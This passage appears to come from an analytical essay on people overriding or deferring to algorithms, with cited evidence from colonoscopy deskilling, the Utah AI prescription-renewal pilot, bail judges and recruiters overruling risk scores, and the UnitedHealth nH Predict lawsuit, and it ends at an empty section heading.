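Agweyu and colleagues suggest that doctors who work with AI every day may become worse at working without it. They cite a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The centres still performed some colonoscopies without AI, so the researchers could compare unaided performance in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

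Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, in colonoscopies done without AI, they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648 patients. A fall of six percentage points in three months would be alarming if the AI had caused it.

The study did not randomise the doctors or include a comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so it cannot rule out other causes. The patients who had colonoscopies without AI in the second period may have been less likely to have adenomas. The centres were also much busier in that period, with 1,382 colonoscopies including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Three months is a short time to lose a skill practised over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have become less watchful when the highlights they had come to expect were missing,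 and better habits might correct that more easily than a loss of skill.

Even a modest loss of skill could matter for a doctor who is expected to override the AI, because overrides help only if the doctor is right often enough. The AI will keep overall results high until it fails or is given a kind of case it handles badly, so a hospital may not notice the decline. The pilots of Air France flight 447 faced this problem when their autopilot disconnected and they had to fly manually.

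Hospitals could have doctors read some cases unaided and record how well they do. If the AI improves detection, however, the patients in those cases would get slightly worse care so that doctors could keep up their skills. A doctor could avoid most of that harm by writing down an opinion before looking at the AI's answer.

Dividing cases by confidence could also weaken doctors' training. Trainees normally learn what healthy lungs look like by reading thousands of ordinary X-rays. If the AI handles those, trainees will see mainly the difficult ones and have less experience of normal lungs to compare them with.

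### Where AI can act without a doctor

Most medical AI still advises a doctor, but regulators have allowed some exceptions. Since 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration has permitted a program called IDx-DR to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs without a doctor interpreting them. Patients with a positive result then see a specialist.

Blake (2026) reports in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that the company Vara received European certification in September 2026 for software that can report normal breast screens in 32 countries without a radiologist. This goes further in dividing cases between software and radiologists than MASAI, where at least one radiologist read every mammogram. If the software wrongly cleared a woman, she would have little reason to ask for another reading, because she would not know anything was wrong.

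In January 2026, Utah agreed to let the company Doctronic test the use of AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs that a licensed clinician had already prescribed. The AI may not handle controlled substances or change a patient's treatment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a clinician to authorise every prescription in the first of three phases. In the second, doctors will check a 10% sample of the AI's decisions, and in the third they will check random samples.

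Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it began. Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the rest, leaving 3% of the recommended renewals that neither doctor approved. When the AI declined to renew a prescription, doctors thought it was too cautious 31% of the time.

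At those rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of 1,000 requests, including about 22 that neither doctor would approve. If doctors checked only one case in ten, they would not see about 19 of those 22. Many of these renewals would probably do no harm, since Doctronic rated the risk from the disagreements it reported as minor to moderate at most. But the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, and their agreement with the AI does not show that patients did well. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had begun its own review.

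The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state kept the pilot going and set up a joint working group with the board. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that Utah had four such pilots by October. One path lets AI issue first prescriptions for acne, but a doctor must still review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

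The doctor who signed a prescription is normally responsible if a renewal causes harm. Once doctors stop authorising each renewal, it will be less clear who is responsible. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law, said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts had not settled whether the company behind an AI would bear the same responsibility. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

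Federal rules for medical devices that use generative AI are also unsettled, and the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on them in August. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want the agency to make developers responsible for the devices' safety and performance. The groups argue that developers are best placed to evaluate the devices.

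## Hiring managers and bail judges who overrule scores

In the experiments with doctors, people often did badly at combining an AI's answer with their own. Experts who overrule a score help only if they do so in the right cases. Two large studies tested this on real decisions, one in hiring and one in bail courts. Recruiters who more often rejected a job test's ratings made worse hires, and about nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm they overruled.

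### Recruiters and a job test

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test covered personality, technical skills and how applicants would handle situations at work. An algorithm then rated each applicant green, yellow or red, based on how earlier workers' answers related to their performance. The firms encouraged their recruiters to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

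The researchers mainly measured how long new workers stayed. The median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training, so retention mattered a great deal to the firms. The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed about 25% longer. The test clearly contained useful information, but nobody compared its choices directly with those of recruiters working alone.

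Hoffman and colleagues measured overrides by counting one exception for every higher-rated applicant left unhired each time a recruiter hired a lower-rated one. They divided this count by the largest number of exceptions the recruiter could have made. Suppose six green (higher-rated) and four yellow (lower-rated) applicants compete for two jobs, and the recruiter hires one of each. Five greens are left unhired, so there are five exceptions. Hiring two yellows would have made 12 exceptions, six for each hire, so the exception rate is 5/12, or 42%. Across 445 recruiters and about 91,000 hires, the average rate was 22%.

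Recruiters who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. They should have hired better workers if recruiters made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed. Among recruiters at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with stays about 6% shorter. The researchers estimate that workers would stay about 15% longer at a firm whose recruiters were among the 10% least inclined to make exceptions than at one whose recruiters were among the 10% most inclined.

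Hoffman and colleagues concluded that many exceptions came from bias or mistakes. A recruiter might favour people with similar interests, for example, or overestimate their ability to judge character in an interview. But the researchers could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have happened because green applicants turned the job down. The pattern held when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where that explanation was less likely.

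They also looked at applicants whom a recruiter passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Passed-over greens stayed only about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, which could be chance. These comparisons may make the test look better than it is, because the recruiters eventually hired these applicants and may never have hired the weaker ones.

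Recruiters might also have accepted shorter stays in return for more productive workers. The researchers had data on hourly output for about a quarter of hires, and recruiters who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people.

The study is good evidence that frequent overriding is a warning sign in this kind of job. It does not show that the firms should have banned overrides, since it compared recruiters who made many exceptions with those who made fewer, and the firms did not assign discretion at random. These recruiters also rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. A manager hiring a surgeon or an engineer for their own team may know more of what a test cannot measure.

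### Bail judges and the people they detain

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020. Bail judges decide whether defendants go free before trial. The law in this city required them to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

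Before each decision, the judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for each kind of misconduct. The algorithm used a simple points system based on facts such as age and previous arrests. It recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest score for a new arrest, and release for the rest. Judges could override it for any reason, and they rejected 54% of its recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release.

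It is hard to tell whether these overrides were right. When a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody finds out whether that person would have missed court or committed a new offence. Comparing only released defendants would introduce selection bias, because judges chose them partly for seeming safe. If Angelova and colleagues had assumed the best or the worst about everyone in detention, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

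They got around the problem by comparing judges. Judges worked in shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random. Some judges released just over 70% of defendants and others more than 95%. The defendants whom lenient judges released therefore show how some of the people whom strict judges detained would have behaved.

Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who release 80% see misconduct by 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see misconduct by 13%. Extending that trend suggests that the misconduct rate would be 14% if the court released everyone below that score. Angelova and colleagues repeated this for a range of scores to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at different release rates. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate, so a judge would not count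 as less accurate just for wanting to release more people than the algorithm recommended.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm (95% confidence interval about 78% to 100%). About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though that estimate is much less certain (roughly 41% to 97%).

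The method extends a line beyond most of the data, but the main result does not depend heavily on this. The researchers also extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, then made the assumption most favourable to the judges, that everyone else the algorithm would have released would have committed misconduct. Under that assumption, at least 87% of judges would still have done worse than the algorithm.

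They also estimate, with less certainty, that releasing everyone would have led to a misconduct rate of 14.7%, lower than the 15.9% among the people judges actually released. If so, the people detained were safer on average than those released. But the 95% confidence interval for the 14.7% runs from about 12.7% to 16.7%, so the difference could be due to chance.

### What set the better judges apart

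An estimated 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. To find out how these judges differed, Angelova and colleagues classed every judge with at least a 90% estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm as low-skill. They classed the rest as high-skill, though some of these probably did worse than the algorithm too. Compared with the algorithm at the same release rates, misconduct was 1.5 percentage points lower under the high-skill judges and 3.5 points higher under the low-skill judges.

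The high-skill judges did not override less often or have more experience than the other judges, and a law degree made no clear difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this was the only significant result among the eight characteristics tested. Eight tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time.

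Both groups also used the facts behind the score in much the same way. They differed in how they used private information:

- Low-skill judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact did much to predict misconduct.
- They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, which did predict misconduct.
- They set money bail about 10 percentage points more often than high-skill judges did for defendants with the same score. High-skill judges more often required drug or alcohol treatment, or supervision.
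- After an unrelated defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points over their next four shifts. High-skill judges' rate barely changed.

In a survey, low-skill judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while high-skill judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Both groups had access to private information, but only the high-skill judges seem to have known which of it mattered.

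Judges had little information beyond the written report, and they generally decided from it before the hearing. Hearings took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. Prosecutors almost never attended, and public defenders said little. A judge who questioned defendants properly might learn more, though the college counsellors in Meehl's review gained nothing from their interviews.

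### Judges who want something the score leaves out

A score that predicts misconduct cannot measure a judge's mercy or concern for a defendant's children. A judge may knowingly release a high-risk defendant so that she can look after her baby, and the study would count that choice against the judge's accuracy.

Angelova and colleagues answer that the law did not allow judges in this city to pursue such aims. They also tested whether some of these aims could explain the results. To allow for judges caring more about violent crime than missed court dates, they counted only new violent offences, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and the results were similar. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be racially fairer, which is evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. When the researchers split defendants by race, age, education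 or seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group.

These checks make it unlikely that other aims explain the whole result, but they cannot rule out aims that do not follow those divisions, such as keeping a parent at home. If a court wants judges to consider such aims, it should not evaluate their overrides by misconduct alone. The role of other aims is clearer in sentencing, where judges may legally weigh punishment and rehabilitation as well as risk.

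Judges may also want to protect themselves from blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in marginal cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to judges, who could point to it if a defendant went on to commit a crime.

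### Why an employer might leave a less accurate person in charge

Even if an AI makes better decisions than a worker, taking away the worker's authority could make them stop trying. Athey, Bryan and Gans analyse this problem in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) by adapting Aghion and Tirole's model of bosses and subordinates so that an AI does the boss's research.

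The employer first gives the final decision to either the AI or the worker. The worker then chooses how much effort to spend learning about the options. After that, the one without authority reports its findings, and the other decides.

The symbols are the same as before: *E* and *e* are the AI's and the worker's chances of learning the facts, *B* is the employer's gain from the best option, which the AI picks if it can, and *c* is the fraction of that gain from the worker's favourite. If the AI has authority, the employer's expected gain follows the same formula as the boss's:

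*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *c* × *B*

If the worker has authority, the employer can expect:

*e* × *c* × *B* + (1 − *e*) × *E* × *B*

If the worker's effort were the same either way, the employer should give the AI authority. Doing so makes a difference only when the worker and the AI have both learned the facts, and the employer then gets *B* instead of *c* × *B*. But the worker does less research when the AI has authority, because that research affects the decision only if the AI has failed to find an answer.

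In an invented example, the best option is worth 100 to the employer and the worker's favourite is worth 90. The AI learns the facts half the time. The worker values their favourite at 0.6 and the AI's choice at 0.3, and effort *e* costs them *e*²/2. A worker with authority gains 0.45 from learning the facts, because they get 0.6 instead of a half chance of 0.3. A worker without authority gains only 0.30, because they get 0.6 only in the half of cases where the AI fails to learn the facts. Given this cost of effort, the worker does best by setting *e* equal to the gain.

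| Who has authority | Worker's chance of learning the facts | Employer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | 45% | 68 |
| AI | 30% | 63.5 |
| AI, if the worker's effort did not fall | 45% | about 70 |

The employer does better by leaving the worker in charge, even though the worker learns the facts less often than the AI and then makes a slightly worse choice for the employer. If the AI learns the facts more than 87.5% of the time, this is no longer true, because the worker's effort matters too little.

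Athey and colleagues also conclude that an employer may do better with a less reliable AI than with the best one available, because workers make more effort when they cannot count on the AI. Under some conditions, the employer may even prefer an AI that recommends things the workers dislike, because they will work harder to avoid its choices.

The model leaves out performance pay, which might keep workers making an effort even without authority. It also assumes that effort uncovers useful information. That may be true for a truck driver who knows about roadworks missing from the map, but it is a poor reason to preserve the authority of a judge whose extra information makes decisions worse than random ones.

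### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether better AI makes people less attentive. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose whom to interview based on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters earned a bonus for accuracy. He randomly gave each recruiter perfect predictions, an AI that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI, and told those who got predictions how accurate theirs were. The table shows approximate results for the 32 applications that followed 12 practice ones, adjusted for differences between recruiters.

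| Help the recruiter received | Recruiter's accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| AI, 75% accurate | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| AI, 85% accurate | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect predictions | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% AI, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Dell'Acqua interprets this as recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel" when the AI is good. But recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI, so it would be more accurate to say that the worse AI made recruiters more careful, perhaps because they felt they had to check it.

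The evidence that better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The difference between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the worse AI had a larger advantage on a second measure, which gave more credit for confident correct answers, but this was only borderline significant.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out a much larger gap. Recruiters with the 85% AI were right only about 74% of the time, so they would have made about 11 more correct decisions per 100 by copying it. By this measure they overrode the AI too often. Even recruiters who had perfect predictions, and were told the predictions were more than 99% correct, were right only about 85% of the time. Collins also doubts that the headline result would replicate. The instructions for the two imperfect AIs differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figures, and the wording may have affected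 how recruiters behaved.

An employer who bought the 75% AI to keep recruiters alert would therefore have gained little or nothing. Letting the 85% AI decide alone would have worked better in this task, where only mathematical ability counted. Hiring usually involves more than that, and the experiment did not test what happens when recruiters lose their authority, which is the central question in Athey and colleagues' model.

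### AI interviews with people making the decision

An employer can also use AI to gather information and leave the hiring decision to people. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every case, human recruiters decided whom to hire after assessing the interview and a standardised test.

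*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that the firm received 70,884 applications and that the main comparison covered 53,660 of them. Applicants assigned to the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer and 18% more likely to start work. They were also 17% more likely to still be in the job after 30 days, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

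The AI interviews seem to have led to more offers because they helped recruiters find more suitable people, not because recruiters lowered their standards. The number of people who stayed for a month rose by about as much as the number who started, so those hired after an AI interview were about as likely to stay as those hired after a human one. Empiricrafting's *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?* also reports no significant difference in dismissals.

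Recruiters needed about twice as long to review AI interviews, and technical problems disrupted about 7% of them, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Still, nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI, possibly because it was easier to schedule.

In a July 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel still report a 12% rise in offers and describe the AI agents as a technology for collecting information. This description is helpful because the AI did not recommend anyone. Recruiters therefore had nothing to override, and the results do not show whether they chose better or worse than an algorithm would have. The results do show that an employer can gain from AI without using it to judge applicants. But an interviewer's questions affect what the recruiter learns, so the AI may have influenced decisions that were formally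 the recruiter's.

### Letting only some people override

If most judges override badly and a few do it well, a court could let only the good ones override, but it would have to identify them first. Angelova and colleagues found that skill lasted, since judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted those in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. But even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably.

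An ordinary employer would have less evidence about whether an expert's overrides help. Suppose a right override helps as much as a wrong one hurts, so an expert needs to be right more than half the time. By the standard sample-size formula, an employer would need to know the outcomes of about 190 overrides to have an 80% chance of recognising an expert who is right in 60% of them. For an expert who is right in 70%, about 50 would be enough. Recruiters in Hoffman and colleagues' study averaged about 200 hires each after the test was introduced, but only some of those were exceptions, and nobody knows how the applicants they rejected would have performed.

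Job titles and seniority are poor substitutes for a track record. Years of experience did not predict which judges were good at overriding scores. In Dell'Acqua's study, more experienced recruiters gained less from perfect predictions than less experienced ones did, apparently because they were more inclined to trust their own judgment.

A firm can cap overrides without identifying which managers make good ones. Hoffman and colleagues mention theoretical work by Frankel in which a firm does best, under certain conditions, by limiting how many exceptions each manager may make. Managers would have to save their exceptions for the strongest cases, which works only if they tend to be right when they feel most certain. A cap would also restrict the few who do know better, and neither study of real overrides tested one.

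A blunter method is to make people justify overrides or take the blame for mistakes. Requiring a written reason might discourage a recruiter from acting on a vague impression, and it would give the employer a record to learn from. Threatening blame is riskier, because people may start choosing whatever is safest for themselves. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, and that they returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so the extra detentions did not make the public noticeably safer.

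Training could help without taking authority from anyone. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the most important facts not included in the score, such as whether a defendant can afford bail. This is promising, but they identified those facts by comparing judges with each other and have not shown that teaching judges about them improves their decisions.

Letting only some judges override scores is also unfair to defendants, whose chance of having a person reconsider the score would depend on who is on duty that night. The court could instead send every proposed override to a small panel of judges with good records. In this city, six judges, about a tenth of the total, would each have had to review around 330 cases a year. That seems manageable when hearings last under five minutes, although a defendant might have to wait in jail for the panel's answer.

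## UnitedHealth's length-of-stay predictions and the clinicians who disagreed

The bail judges could reject a risk score for any reason. In 2023, the medical news site STAT reported that staff at naviHealth, which the insurer UnitedHealth owns and uses to manage nursing home care, had much less freedom and risked dismissal if they did not keep patients' stays close to the length projected by a program called nH Predict. UnitedHealth denies this and says doctors make every decision to refuse payment. Patients and their families have sued, but no court has yet ruled on which account is right.

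### What nH Predict estimates

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Members of Medicare Advantage plans get their benefits through a private insurer, which receives a largely fixed payment for each member and so gains if it spends less on care. These plans covered 30.8 million people in 2023, just over half of those eligible, according to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024).

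The dispute is about post-acute care, the nursing and therapy that patients receive after a hospital stay, often in a nursing home. Medicare pays for a nursing home stay only while the patient needs skilled care every day and cannot practically get it elsewhere. Competent clinicians can easily disagree about when a frail patient who lives alone no longer meets these conditions.

nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of 6 million, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). It then estimates what care the patient will need and on what date the patient will leave.

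STAT's first story, excerpted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, began with Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The algorithm estimated that she could leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. On the 17th day, her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying. Security Health Plan is not a defendant in the lawsuit.

A prediction can be right on average and still be a poor guide to one patient's needs. Suppose ten similar patients need 8, 10, 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 24 and 28 days of care. A prediction of 16.6 days matches their average exactly. But if the insurer stops paying for each patient's care after 17 days, four patients lose care they need, and one of them loses 11 days.

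### What STAT and the plaintiffs say happened

STAT reporters Casey Ross and Bob Herman used internal sources, confidential company documents and court records. They found that naviHealth had told its case managers to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and later within 1%. Employees told the reporters they could be fired if they did not follow the projections almost exactly, according to the Online News Association's *Denied by AI*. Herman recalls in KFF Health News' *Attack of the Medicare Machines* that he began the story after a source who ran nursing homes complained about refused payments attributed to an algorithm.

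For a projected stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. STAT described the target as an overall one, so a case manager may have been able to balance long stays against short ones. A manager with 100 such patients would have 1,660 projected days and about 17 extra days to divide among them. Giving one patient two more weeks would use up most of those extra days.

The plaintiffs take the 1% target and the claim about discipline from STAT's reporting, and add their own accounts of the insurer overruling treating doctors. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022 and could not start physical therapy until the bones had partly healed. UnitedHealth paid for his nursing home care from 1 to 20 July and then stopped. His therapist's notes still recorded weakness and limited movement, and his family say the company did not review the notes. The family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month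 until he died a year later. UnitedHealth admits it stopped paying but denies the allegation about the notes.

### The company's account

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) relies on staff declarations to describe a different division of work. Care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, may approve care but not refuse it. If a coordinator cannot tell whether a patient still qualifies, a doctor called a medical director reviews the patient's records and decides without relying on nH Predict. The company has about 1,500 coordinators for patients already in a facility and about 122 medical directors.

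By this account, nH Predict helps coordinators and families plan for the patient's return home. It also helps coordinators choose when to review whether the patient still qualifies, though they make the final choice of date. Coordinators have not used it to review admission requests since May 2023, which implies that they did before then.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the paragraph of the complaint about the 1% target and discipline. That paragraph contains several accusations, so a general denial does not show whether the company disputes that a target existed or only how the plaintiffs describe it.

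Parts of both accounts could be true. A coordinator under pressure to match the projection would review the patient as the projected date approached, and would refer the case to a medical director if the patient was not ready to leave. The medical director might never see the projection, but it would have influenced which cases reached them and when. nH Predict would then have some authority, even though a doctor made every refusal. How much authority it had would depend largely on how often medical directors approved more days for these patients.

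### The rise in denials

In October 2024 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that UnitedHealth's denials of nursing home care had accelerated after naviHealth began managing that care. UnitedHealth denied 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, and its denial rate for nursing homes rose ninefold, according to testimony to the North Dakota Legislature (2025). The subcommittee also found that a company committee had approved an "auto authorization model" after learning that the model sped up reviews and increased denials.

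*Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp and colleagues, 2026) cites the rise in refusals as evidence of nH Predict's effect. The rise is suggestive, but naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as its software, any of which could have increased refusals. In addition, the figures cover requests for advance approval, whereas most of the plaintiffs' complaints are about payment that stopped during a stay.

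### The court case

The families filed *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* in November 2023. On 13 February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws they relied on. He allowed two to proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts. UnitedHealth had told members in writing that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make decisions about their care. The court can compare that promise with what the company did without deciding whether any patient was entitled to more care.

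The plaintiffs therefore do not have to prove that nH Predict was inaccurate. The company could have broken its promise if the tool made the decisions, even excellent ones. It could also have kept the promise while getting many decisions wrong, provided medical directors made them after a proper review. What counts as making a decision is hard to settle, because a doctor who signs a refusal without studying it has exercised only formal authority.

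UnitedHealth wanted to begin with evidence about the named plaintiffs alone, but the court refused. In an *Order* (2026) dated 9 March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota told the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, which should help show whether the reported targets were real. It may withhold the tool's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines. Elkins did not decide whether nH Predict was used to make coverage decisions.

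*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's Payer Issues, counted the order as at least a partial win for the plaintiffs in six of seven categories. The judge later gave UnitedHealth another month, until 29 April, because of the volume of records, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

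The newest argument is over whether members overpaid for their insurance. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) contends that they did, because they did not get the review by professionals that UnitedHealth had promised. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs argued that it raised this defence too late, but on 1 September Elkins allowed it to amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). If the defence succeeds, the plaintiffs could prove a broken promise and still recover nothing for their premiums, though they also seek other damages.

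The court has not yet decided whether the families can represent everyone affected. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (May 2026), arguments on that question will continue into 2027 and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, though those dates may have changed.

### What a 90% reversal rate can show

The plaintiffs say nH Predict has a 90% error rate. They base this on their belief that patients win over 90% of appeals against refusals. They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. UnitedHealth denies the allegations about reversals.

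Both figures are weak. The plaintiffs offer the first "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they think is true but cannot yet prove. The second comes from a study of plans sold under the Affordable Care Act, which mostly cover people too young for Medicare. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these refusals and won more than 80% of the appeals. These figures cover every insurer and every kind of care, so they do not give a rate for nH Predict either.

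The plaintiffs won seven of the 14 first appeals whose results they describe, and lost all three of the second-level appeals that followed. Their lawyers chose these cases, so they are not a representative sample, but the results cast some doubt on a 90% success rate.

Even reliable figures would leave the error rate largely unknown, because people who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who do not. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, patients appeal 120 of the refusals, and reviewers overturn 96. If the reviewers are always right, the insurer was wrong in anywhere from 9.6% of cases, if every refusal that nobody appealed was correct, to 97.6%, if all of those were mistakes.

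Two insurers with very different error rates can also have identical appeal records, as in this invented example.

| Per 1,000 refusals | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 200 | 500 |
| Share of wrong refusals appealed | 50% | 20% |
| Share of correct refusals appealed | 2.5% | 4% |
| Appeals | 120 | 120 |
| Appeals won | 100 (83%) | 100 (83%) |
| Wrong refusals left standing | 100 | 400 |

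Insurer B makes two and a half times as many mistakes and leaves four times as many uncorrected, but an outsider who saw only the appeals could not tell the two apart.

A reversal also doesn't always prove that the refusal was a mistake. The plaintiffs themselves allege that UnitedHealth usually pays or fails to contest the claim once an appeal reaches a judge, which an insurer might do because fighting costs more than paying. The patient's condition may also have changed between the refusal and the appeal. And appeals can reveal care that was wrongly refused but not unnecessary care that was paid for, because patients don't appeal approvals.

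A high reversal rate shows that many of the people who appealed had a good case by the reviewers' standards. That is a strong reason to check a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

### Why rare appeals change little for the insurer

Let *a* be the share of refusals that patients appeal and *v* the share of those appeals they win. If the insurer only has to pay for the care it originally refused, and appeals cost it nothing, the share of the savings it keeps is:

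1 − *a* × *v*

With 12% appealed and 80% of those won, the insurer keeps 90.4%. On the plaintiffs' figures it would keep 99.8%.

Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses $4,000 of care to each of 1,000 patients, saving $4 million. If 96 of them appeal successfully, it has to pay $384,000 for their care. To remove the remaining gain, a regulator would have to fine it about $38,000 for each reversal, more than nine times the cost of the care.

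The sum leaves out some costs that give an insurer reason to be careful. A patient who goes home too early may return to hospital at the insurer's expense. According to the complaint, Carol Clemens fell three days after leaving her nursing home and three days later was in hospital with a brain bleed.

A successful appeal may not protect the patient for long. According to his family, Jackie Martin, who had broken his back, received notices on 2, 10 and 16 May 2023 that his coverage would end. He won appeals against the first two, did not appeal the third because he expected another to follow, and died four days after going home. The reviewers could restore his coverage but could not change how the company produced the notices. If coordinators did have targets, a reversal would not have required the company to relax them.

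Patients may also struggle to find out what they are appealing against. After each refusal, Glennette Kell asked for the name of the doctor who had made it, and she says the company would not tell her. The plaintiffs allege that staff refused to release nH Predict's reports, saying they were proprietary. UnitedHealth denies this.

### Was the tool more accurate than clinicians?

The lawsuit does not establish whether nH Predict was a better or worse judge than the clinicians. The plaintiffs' reversal figures show how often refusals were overturned, not how accurate the tool's predictions were. UnitedHealth's description of the tool does not settle the question either, because a tool that is useful for planning may still be worse than a nurse who sees the patient every day.

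Comparing predictions with actual stays would not show whether the predictions or the clinicians were right. If the insurer stops paying on the projected date, many patients will leave around then, and the prediction will look accurate because the insurer acted on it. The database may have a similar flaw, since some of the earlier patients probably also left when their insurers stopped paying. A fairer test would have nH Predict and clinicians each forecast, at admission, when a patient could safely go home. Independent clinicians would then examine the patient during the stay, without knowing either forecast or who was paying.

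### New rules on who may refuse care

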